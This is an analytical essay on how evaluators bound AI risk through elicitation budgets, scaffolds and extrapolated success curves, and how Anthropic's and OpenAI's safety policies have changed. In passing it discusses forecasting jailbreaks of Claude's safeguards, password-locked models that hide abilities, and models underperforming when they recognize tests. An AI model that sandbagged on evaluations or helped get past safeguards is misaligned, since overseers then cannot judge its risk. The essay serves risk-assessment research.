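Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, as a substitute for real attackers. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result is a reasonable upper bound on what they could achieve. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and is probably more skilled. But no red team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep improving scaffolds after the test ends.

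The test's budget then depends on the attacker. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. The checklist in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving the model many attempts where that fits the threat, as in programming, and suggests weaker techniques, such as taking the most common answer, for other cases.

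METR's (2024) example protocol for autonomy tests instead sets the budget at no less than twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For the eight hours of expert work that Anthropic priced at roughly $1,000 in 2023, the minimum would be roughly $2,000. This minimum makes sense for attackers who could hire a person if the model cost more, though it is too low for those who have money but cannot find an expert willing to help.

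Irregular, AISI's partner in the cyber tests, proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high when the budget per attempt is too small for the task, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where cost per success is lowest. That is efficient for someone who wants many successes, but an attacker who wants only one, on a task the model rarely completes, may be willing to spend well beyond that.

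### Measuring a curve instead of a score

Once evaluators have a target budget, they can run the test at several smaller ones and plot how the results change. AISI now does this, and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks within a model's reach stop getting harder as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if a model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This rules out lucky successes, although one may be all an attacker needs for misuse.

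A curve needs many runs to be reliable. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave data-science agents 4, 10 and 20 minutes on each of four competitions and took the median of five successful runs at each limit. Only 23 of the 40 curves showed no drop in performance as the time limit increased. Extra time can occasionally hurt an agent, but much of the decline is probably noise, and *TML-Bench* suggests that stable curves need more runs. METR's protocol has a sensible rule for such cases. If the 95 per cent confidence interval includes the threshold, evaluators should either rerun all the tasks until it no longer does, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold.

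A flat curve of score against time can also be misleading, because agents often quit before their budget runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent stopped by itself in 66 per cent of them, typically after about a third of the time allowed. These early stops accounted for 28 per cent of the flattening in the curve. Agents tended to stop just after submitting a piece of work, whether or not it had improved their score.

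If an agent stops early, an attacker can restart it or tell it to continue. Zheng and colleagues calculated from recorded runs that restarting an agent each time it quit would raise the average score by 4.4 points out of 100 within the same time limit. The two models that stopped earliest ranked last in improvement per hour allowed, but first and second in improvement per hour worked. An evaluator who looked only at the first ranking would underestimate both models. Before treating a plateau as a limit on capability, evaluators should therefore check how much of the budget the agents used.

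### Extending the curve to a larger budget

If the attacker's budget is too large to test, evaluators have to extrapolate. Repeated attempts at one task are the easiest case, because evaluators can estimate p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from a few attempts and then use the repeated-sampling formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, to predict the chance of at least one success in k attempts. But p varies between tasks, and the hardest tasks determine the overall success rate when k is large.

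*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasting methods on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). Each method used a small sample of the attempts to predict the share of problems solved with up to 1,000 attempts each.

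The most common method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100 per cent. An earlier alternative consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts, which could make a model seem safer than it is. Kazdan and colleagues predicted more accurately by estimating how p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is distributed across the problems, using a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), and then averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over that distribution. They also devoted more of their sample to the hardest problems, since easy ones provide almost no information about results at large k.

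This method assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from their failures, as many scaffolds allow. Kazdan and colleagues also had too little data to measure success rates below one in 10,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely the most effective of many prompts would be to get past a Claude model's safeguards and draw out dangerous chemical or biological information. For each prompt in a small sample, they measured p, the probability of the harmful output. They then took the ten highest values, fitted a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts.

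Forecasts made from 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 prompts in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. In a broader comparison, the method underestimated the most effective prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. A factor of ten is still a wide error, since an attacker might need only a tenth as many attempts as the forecast implied. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

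The evidence is thinner for long agent runs. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two simulated attacks rose in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau in the range tested. Extending this trend is the natural way to forecast results at larger budgets, but the trend must eventually flatten because no model can complete more than all of the steps. AISI still lists predicting high-compute results from runs with less compute as an open question. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) adds that the rate at which an agent improves with compute depends on the model, prompts, tools, procedure and type of task, so a curve measured with one scaffold may be wrong for another.

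### Adding an allowance for better scaffolds

The size of the allowance depends on how good the original elicitation was. In guidelines that accompany its protocol, METR (2024) has evaluators improve their agent on one set of tasks and then measure it on another. They sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works everywhere. The agent refuses on ethical grounds, gives up with most of its budget left, or receives instructions that a bug has cut short. Evaluators should repair these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
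- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the practice tasks, but leave those that occur in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. Evaluators can treat these either way, provided they have tried to fix them on the practice tasks if they let them stand.

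The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR recommends having another team try to beat the score later. It also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability until it receives a password. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare elicitation techniques, because the researchers know what a good technique should find. METR called its guidelines informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

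METR (2024) also tried to measure how much elicitation adds, using 195 fairly easy agent tasks and a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. The raw version of GPT-4 completed 5 per cent in a simple scaffold, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30 per cent. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These additions raised the result to 38 per cent, but that gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent work, but noted that it had used a limited set of techniques and did not have full access to the weights.

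Other comparisons give a larger gap. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 per cent of the bugs in a standard software benchmark with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold for the same model fixed 62 per cent, but it used more inference compute and had prompts written for that benchmark. An allowance of 8 points would not have come close to covering this difference of about 29 points.

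Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation, 54 and 87 per cent for the best models of January 2026. When they checked their method against past results on six other benchmarks, its typical error was about 10 percentage points, much less than the 33-point gap between the two forecasts. They warned that both forecasts might be too low because neither accounted for growth in inference compute. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel proposed predicting such gains directly for use in risk assessments, but they presented the proposal as preparation for experiments they had not yet run.

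A model may also underperform when it recognizes a test, in which case even a generous allowance for scaffolds may not be enough.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50 of 100 simulated attacks. The attacker is a criminal group that can spend $10,000 on each target. The evaluators can afford at most $1,000 per attempt, because five attempts at each simulated attack would cost up to $500,000 at that limit and up to $5 million at $10,000 per attempt.

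Testers measure success rates of 12, 19 and 26 per cent at $10, $100 and $1,000, a gain of 7 points for every tenfold increase in spending. They extrapolate this trend to $10,000. Then they allow for prices to fall fivefold before the next test, and for a new scaffold that improves results as much as ten times more inference would.

| Step | Equivalent spending per attempt at today's prices | Success rate |
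|---|---|---|
| Measured | $10 | 12% |
| Measured | $100 | 19% |
| Measured | $1,000 | 26% |
| Extended to the group's budget | $10,000 | 33% |
| With prices five times lower | $50,000 | 38% |
| With the better scaffold | $500,000 | 45% |

The central estimate is a little below the 50 per cent threshold. If the data are also consistent with a gain of 9 points per tenfold increase in spending, the final figure could be 26 + 9 × log₁₀(500), or just over 50 per cent. A cautious developer would then treat the threshold as reached, even though the model completed only a quarter of the attacks in the most expensive test.

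The scaffold allowance is the weakest part of the calculation because it assumes that a new scaffold works like extra spending. If a scaffold supplies a skill that the model lacked at any level of spending, as the Incalmo hacking toolkit did for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the whole curve can jump.

### Stronger tests before release

Testing with larger budgets and better elicitation can reveal a danger before outsiders have the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it can act on the result only before release.

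The common objection to larger tests is cost. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of its 71 cyber tasks cost about $3,600. If cost rose in proportion to the token limit, the same tests with a billion tokens per attempt would cost about $71,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Ruling out rare successes is much more expensive. The 2,800 attempts per task calculated earlier would cost about $2 million at AISI's original token limit, and would cover only one scaffold and one kind of danger. By comparison, METR designed its whole protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

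A more serious objection is that the forecast in such a test can fail without warning. AISI had fitted a steady trend to the growth of cyber time horizons, then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded it. Those were new models, but a new method can also make an old model exceed what its budget curve predicted, and spending more on the original test would not reveal this.

Strong elicitation may also spread the capability it is meant to measure. A participant in the discussion under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argued that public evaluators either miss relevant capabilities and create false confidence, or do competitive work on improving AI. Another doubted that commercial scaffolds would do far better on standard software tests than the ones evaluators already use. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by publishing their results and budgets but not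 their best scaffolds, though this makes the results harder for others to check.

### Repeated tests after release

Redwood Research recommends dividing time into periods short enough that little changes within each, and testing again at the start of each one. The allowance then has to last only until the next test, as with Anthropic's three-month check. Each new test also shows how far off the last allowance was, which is the retrospective check METR asked for.

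Like that check, the approach cannot help once the weights are public, and it misses scaffolds the evaluators do not know about. Even a well-known scaffold can be in use for weeks before the next test.

Tests also become too easy to be useful, as AISI's cyber suite did once Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could solve nearly all of its longest tasks. METR warned that a developer whose model has just crossed a threshold is under pressure to write replacement tests that give the answer it wants, and has ample opportunity to do so. METR recommends having independent experts examine the new tests, in public where possible.

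If a model stays on the developer's servers, retesting it when new scaffolds appear is still better than making a larger allowance for them, because the developer can measure their effect instead of guessing it.

### Tests of the whole system

Evaluators can also test the model, scaffold and budget together and report the result for that combination. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report capability as a function of inference compute and to state the rest of the protocol. A reader could then tell, for example, that a low score came from a test with a budget of 2 million tokens and a simple loop. A developer can also enforce the tested conditions in its own products by offering only the tools it tested and limiting the tokens per task.

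But customers with direct access to the model can use their own scaffolds, and they can avoid a per-task limit by splitting a long job into several short ones. A developer can't test every scaffold that outsiders might build, but it can test the strongest public ones and at least one specialist toolkit for each kind of danger. Such tests would have revealed the difference between 33 and 62 per cent that Pimpale and colleagues found. They would not cover a toolkit that a criminal group or a government keeps secret.

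A result for a whole system also supports fewer decisions than a result for a model. It can justify releasing a product with a given set of tools and limits, but not weak protection for the weights, because someone who stole them would not be bound by the product's scaffold or spending limit.

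## How has Anthropic revised its policy?

Anthropic's policy has become broader and less precise. Version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced most of the fixed numbers in the 2023 policy with general duties. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced much of the promise to hold back unsafe models with a promise to report on their risks. The later versions put more emphasis on how people use a model but allow more time to respond when a model improves without a change to its weights.

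To compare what each version requires Anthropic to reassess, and by when, suppose that Anthropic has just finished a full round of tests on a Claude model that is already on sale. A month later, someone publishes a scaffold that makes the model much better at a dangerous task. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to reassess the model at the next three-month check, if that check applied to models already on sale.

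### Version 2.0: duties in place of numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) removed that doubt by covering existing models as well as new ones. Version 2.0 requires a full assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model meets this condition if its improvement on automated tests in risky fields at least matches what a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring, or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. Anthropic counts better prompts and agent scaffolds as part of that progress.

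The six months are calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure these improvements, so the interval is the same whether progress is slow or sudden. In the example, the scaffold appears in the first month, but the next assessment isn't due until the sixth, and Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month after that. The effective-compute condition might not help, because Anthropic defines it by the performance of a pretrained model before anyone adds a scaffold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may order an earlier assessment but does not have to.

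Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Its record from the first year gives this some support. Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and that the delay had improved the elicitation. It also disclosed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N, which is one of the simplest forms of inference-time search. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

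Anthropic's own figures suggest that post-training enhancements could have used up a model's safety margin if checks came every six months, but not if they came every three. To define a threshold for AI research, Anthropic broke down the yearly growth in effective compute at the frontier into 4.2x from more computation, 2.8x from better training algorithms and, by an informal estimate, 3x from post-training enhancements. At 3x a year, enhancements add about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six, and the 2023 rules could leave a model with a margin of only 1.5x.

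Anthropic avoided the contradiction by dropping the 6x buffer in the same revision. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that it had never designed its tests in one field around the 6x figure, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. That seemed acceptable while capability rose smoothly with scale, but Anthropic expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

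Anthropic also dropped the limit of 1 per cent of training cost, and the ten tries and $1,000 of inference in the autonomy tests, saying that specific methods go out of date. Evaluators must instead match the effort they expect from realistic attackers. They have to assume that someone might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so they test versions of the model without safety training. They also consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and at a minimum they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

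This rule is better in principle, because a cap on the cost of preparing a model did not clearly cover the cost of running it. But Anthropic did not say how much money or how many attempts or tokens a realistic attacker has, so two evaluators could both follow the rule with budgets that differ a hundredfold.

Version 2.0 also replaced preset tests with an "affirmative case", an argument that the model is far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic cannot make that argument, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, since a model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it is safe. Anthropic said that preset tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

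The argument has one large exception, because Anthropic only has to show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" techniques are those a moderately resourced group could use without secret information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Anthropic therefore has to allow for ordinary progress in the months after a test, but not for the much better scaffold in the example if it was unexpected. It might not have to allow for an elaborate private hacking toolkit either.

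If Anthropic found that a scaffold had taken a model past a threshold, version 2.0 required stronger safeguards, or interim ones such as blocking certain answers or handing risky subjects to a weaker model. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one that was still below the threshold. Mowshowitz had asked for much the same in 2023, but as a first step rather than a last resort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same conditions for retesting.

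### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting its policy in version 3.0. Language models had been little more than chat interfaces in 2023, but now they could browse the web, run code and carry out many-step tasks alone. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

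Anthropic also revised the policy because governments had moved slowly and some of the safeguards for future models looked impossible for one company to implement. It therefore separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone.

The new thresholds apply to "AI systems", and some depend on use as well as capability. One, which has no close equivalent in the 2023 policy, covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. A developer could bring an unchanged model to this threshold by giving it more tools and permissions.

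However, none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers cyber attacks. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 had at least listed them as a capability to keep under assessment. This is a serious omission for a policy meant to cope with scaffolds, even if Anthropic tests for hacking under other procedures, because hacking is the field with the clearest evidence that larger token budgets and specialist toolkits matter.

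Anthropic's main duty under the policy is now to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. These include any internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Including them helps account for scaffolding and inference-time search, because such research probably involves the company's best scaffolds and largest inference budgets.

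In the example, the next Risk Report has to cover the model because it is on sale. The report must give the results of capability evaluations, but Anthropic has not promised to rerun those evaluations with the latest scaffold. Since version 3.4, a report may also have a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. If the scaffold appeared just after the cutoff, about seven months could pass before Anthropic had to discuss it in public.

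Anthropic must also publish analyses between reports, but neither rule requiring this clearly covers the example of an old model in a new scaffold. The first applies when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, and a new scaffold is not a model release. The second gives Anthropic 30 days after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than every model it has already analyzed. It is unclear whether a new scaffold can make an already analyzed model meet that test. The 30 days also start only when Anthropic makes the determination, which could be long after the scaffold goes into use.

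| Version | When Anthropic must reassess the model in the example | What follows if the model is now dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | At the next three-month check, if that covers models on sale | No new customers, a check of existing uses, added safeguards |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | After six months of accumulated enhancements, with about a month to finish | Stronger or interim safeguards, and withdrawal if they fail |
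| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | In the next Risk Report, three to six months after the last | A public analysis of the risk, existing protections kept or improved, no general duty to withdraw |

### A threshold that depends on cost

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0. In that version, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this test with two conditions, either of which is enough. One is that Anthropic's models could do the work of its whole research staff, including engineers, at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of 5. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably comes from automated research.

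Acceleration counts as dramatic if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9x. Doubling the rate would produce two years of progress in one year, for a gain of 81x.

The cost condition makes inference spending part of the definition of a dangerous capability. Suppose a model with a scaffold and extensive search could do all the researchers' work, but at 50 times the cost of employing them. It would not meet the replacement condition. If prices then fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for a given level of capability, the cost would come within a factor of 5 of the researchers' cost after 12 to 17 months. Some of that fall would come from newer models, but cheaper hardware or a more efficient scaffold could also make an old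 model meet the condition, and Anthropic would notice only if it kept checking the price.

A limit on cost makes sense for research, which needs a lot of work every day, but much less sense for weapons, where one success may be enough. Anthropic does not apply the limit to weapons. Since version 3.3, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons instead describes a well-resourced team, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. An evaluator could work out an inference budget from that description, although Anthropic does not give one.

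The acceleration condition has no limit on cost, so it could apply to an expensive system that the replacement condition excludes. Anthropic made the condition harder to meet in version 3.4. Progress must now be twice the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much, as well as twice the pace it would expect without AI. If AI tools sped up research dramatically but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged, the condition would not apply. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and that this has been hard to define.

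### Elicitation in the Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to include evaluations, but doesn't require it to state the scaffold, number of attempts or token budget used. A report can therefore meet every requirement and still omit the information that McFadyen and colleagues say readers need to interpret a score.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR reviewed that part, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model scored too high on most of the autonomy tests for them to be informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It also considered whether modest improvements to scaffolding or tools might let the model stand in for a junior employee within three months.

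The question about the next three months is the kind of forecast version 2.0 had called for, and it deals directly with a model whose weights stay the same. Employees are well placed to answer it because they use the model every day with the company's own tools. But a survey of 16 people does not measure how the model performs at different levels of spending, and their employer has a strong interest in the answer. The question is also limited to modest improvements, so it does not cover a scaffold that turns out to be much better.

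*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's production software. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

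Observing real work in this way captures whatever scaffolds and budgets the company uses, so nobody has to guess at the right set-up, as they would with a benchmark. But the evidence arrives only once the model is already doing the work, which leaves no safety buffer. The method also cannot be used to assess weapons risks, because nobody can wait for real cases.

The second report showed that the new rules also cover models outsiders cannot use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. But the August *Risk Report* lists four main limitations of its analysis of misaligned AI, and none of the headings mentions scaffolds. The limitations are possible sudden changes in capability "with scale", hidden capabilities, models that recognize tests, and forms of misalignment that are hard to find.

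### Has flexibility weakened the commitment?

Critics can point to a commitment that Anthropic gave up. The company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The promises to delay that remain in version 3.4 apply to models past the automated-research threshold, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. A scaffold that made a model much more useful to weapons builders would not trigger these promises.

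The timing of some changes also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence, and that doing so was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. METR had warned in 2024 that developers would be under pressure to rewrite tests just as their models reached a limit, and changing the limit itself goes further than that.

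Losing the old threshold made less practical difference than it may seem. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already adopted and plans to maintain, and a written case about the dangers of misaligned models, which the Risk Reports now contain. But outsiders can no longer say that Anthropic has crossed a fixed threshold it set for itself.

Anthropic mainly replies that safety depends on the whole industry. It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that pauses loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument was not entirely new in 2026, since a footnote in version 2.0 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

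This is a reasonable defense of the weaker promises about safeguards and pauses, which can be very costly for a company that acts alone, but it does not justify weaker promises about testing. Anthropic can rerun its evaluations with a new scaffold whatever its competitors do, and the cost is small for a frontier developer.

The case for looser testing rules has to depend on Anthropic's other reply, that fixed methods go out of date. A particular scaffold or a $1,000 budget does go out of date, but that is a less convincing reason to have no figures at all, because Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026 and could have updated a budget just as often. A rule to retest the strongest models whenever a major new scaffold appears would not depend on any one method either.

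Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the Risk Reports, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this had been a mistake, because the August edition revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose. For example, it revealed that Anthropic had failed to apply a safeguard for eleven months, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic lowered its February verdict as a result. Outsiders might have known less under a stricter policy without such reports. Mowshowitz is assuming, though, that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst problems.

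Outside review is a partial check on that. The policy requires it only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. METR's May 2026 review of the February report was therefore more than the policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could test a model in the company's own scaffolds and with its budgets, which other outside evaluators can rarely do.

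Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force in early December 2026, according to Anthropic. The policy allows the company to do more than it requires, and at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

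## How have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers revised theirs?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both dropped the rules that tied new tests to growth in effective compute. Both now tell their evaluators to use good scaffolds, and Google DeepMind also mentions inference compute, but neither sets a budget. Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI can also count a new agent as a reason to test, even if the model inside it is old.

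### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It replaces the four risk levels of the 2023 beta with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by a route that already exists, and OpenAI may then deploy it only with adequate safeguards. A model reaches Critical if it opens up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and the framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had.

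The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold. In 2023, a model had to be able to attack previously unknown flaws in any software project. Now a "tool-augmented model" meets the threshold if it can do this in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

The self-improvement thresholds describe a model's effect on OpenAI's own research. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way it can reach Critical is by producing a new generation of model, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's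 later threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires only a doubling of the pace.

Thresholds of this kind automatically account for scaffolds and inference spending, since researchers use the best of both that the company has. But the evidence arrives late. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent.

Version 2 has no threshold for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI thought its account of how this ability could cause harm was too immature, so it moved the ability to a list of subjects for further research. A scaffold with memory and retries improves this ability. The 2023 version had separate thresholds for model autonomy, but autonomy now matters mainly when a model has already reached High or Critical in another field. OpenAI then has to report on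 its safeguards against the model acting harmfully by itself.

### The best available scaffold

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the most that its assumed attacker could get out of a model. Evaluators use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and promises to take this uncertainty into account.

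That is clearer than the "worst known case" of 2023, but an outsider would struggle to check whether OpenAI had followed it, because OpenAI does not specify a number of attempts, a token limit, a budget or how much it allows for uncertainty. The most capable setting is also only what a user can choose for one attempt, and an attacker with a verifier can run a hundred attempts at that setting.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires less fine-tuning in tests than the beta did. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test copies of a model fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Now the testing effort depends on the access it expects attackers to have, and it gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release. This suggests that evaluators can skip fine-tuning when the weights stay private. Anthropic's assumption that someone might steal the weights is safer, because a thief can fine-tune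 a model as freely as someone who downloaded it legally.

### What triggers a new assessment at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the rule that required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". None of the twelve entries in its change log mentions the removal of either trigger. At the eightfold yearly growth in compute that Amodei described in 2023, compute doubles every four months, so the doubling trigger could have required about three rounds of tests a year.

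OpenAI now assesses any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already covers the risk. It gives four examples:

- a frontier model that it plans to release
- an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including an important agent that only OpenAI's staff use
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features
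- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

The second and third examples are a real improvement because neither requires new weights. If a much better scaffold appears a month after a full round of tests and OpenAI builds it into a product or a major internal agent, OpenAI should assess the result before deploying it. But if an outsider publishes the scaffold, OpenAI is not deploying anything, so none of the examples applies. In that case, OpenAI has promised only to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", with no deadline.

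The new rule is weaker than the old one for models still in training. OpenAI will assess a model partway through development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If poor elicitation has made the forecast too low, OpenAI may skip the test that would have corrected it.

### Automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI gave this as a reason to automate more of its tests, but not as a reason to drop the doubling rule.

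Version 2 calls the automated tests Scalable Evaluations. OpenAI runs them on every covered model before deployment, and each has a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. Deep Dives are slower and check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. They can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and work by independent evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the automated results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a Deep Dive. If no score reaches its preset level, the group can end the assessment without a Deep Dive.

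The budget for the automated tests therefore matters a great deal, but OpenAI doesn't state it. AISI's cyber tests showed that a model may do far less with a small token budget than with a large one. If the automated tests used a small budget, the model could miss the preset score, and nobody would then order the slower test that might have revealed what it can do with a larger one. Automated tests can run for a long time, since an agent can work overnight without supervision, but a company with frequent releases has a reason to keep them short.

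Some observers suspected that OpenAI made the revision to save time. The Decoder noted that it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said automation let it balance speed and thoroughness well. That is plausible for tests that a program can grade, but less so for biology, where the automated tests are very different from the dangerous task.

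In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the new structure was more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Stein-Perlman was particularly worried about the cyber threshold, because it is the only one that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

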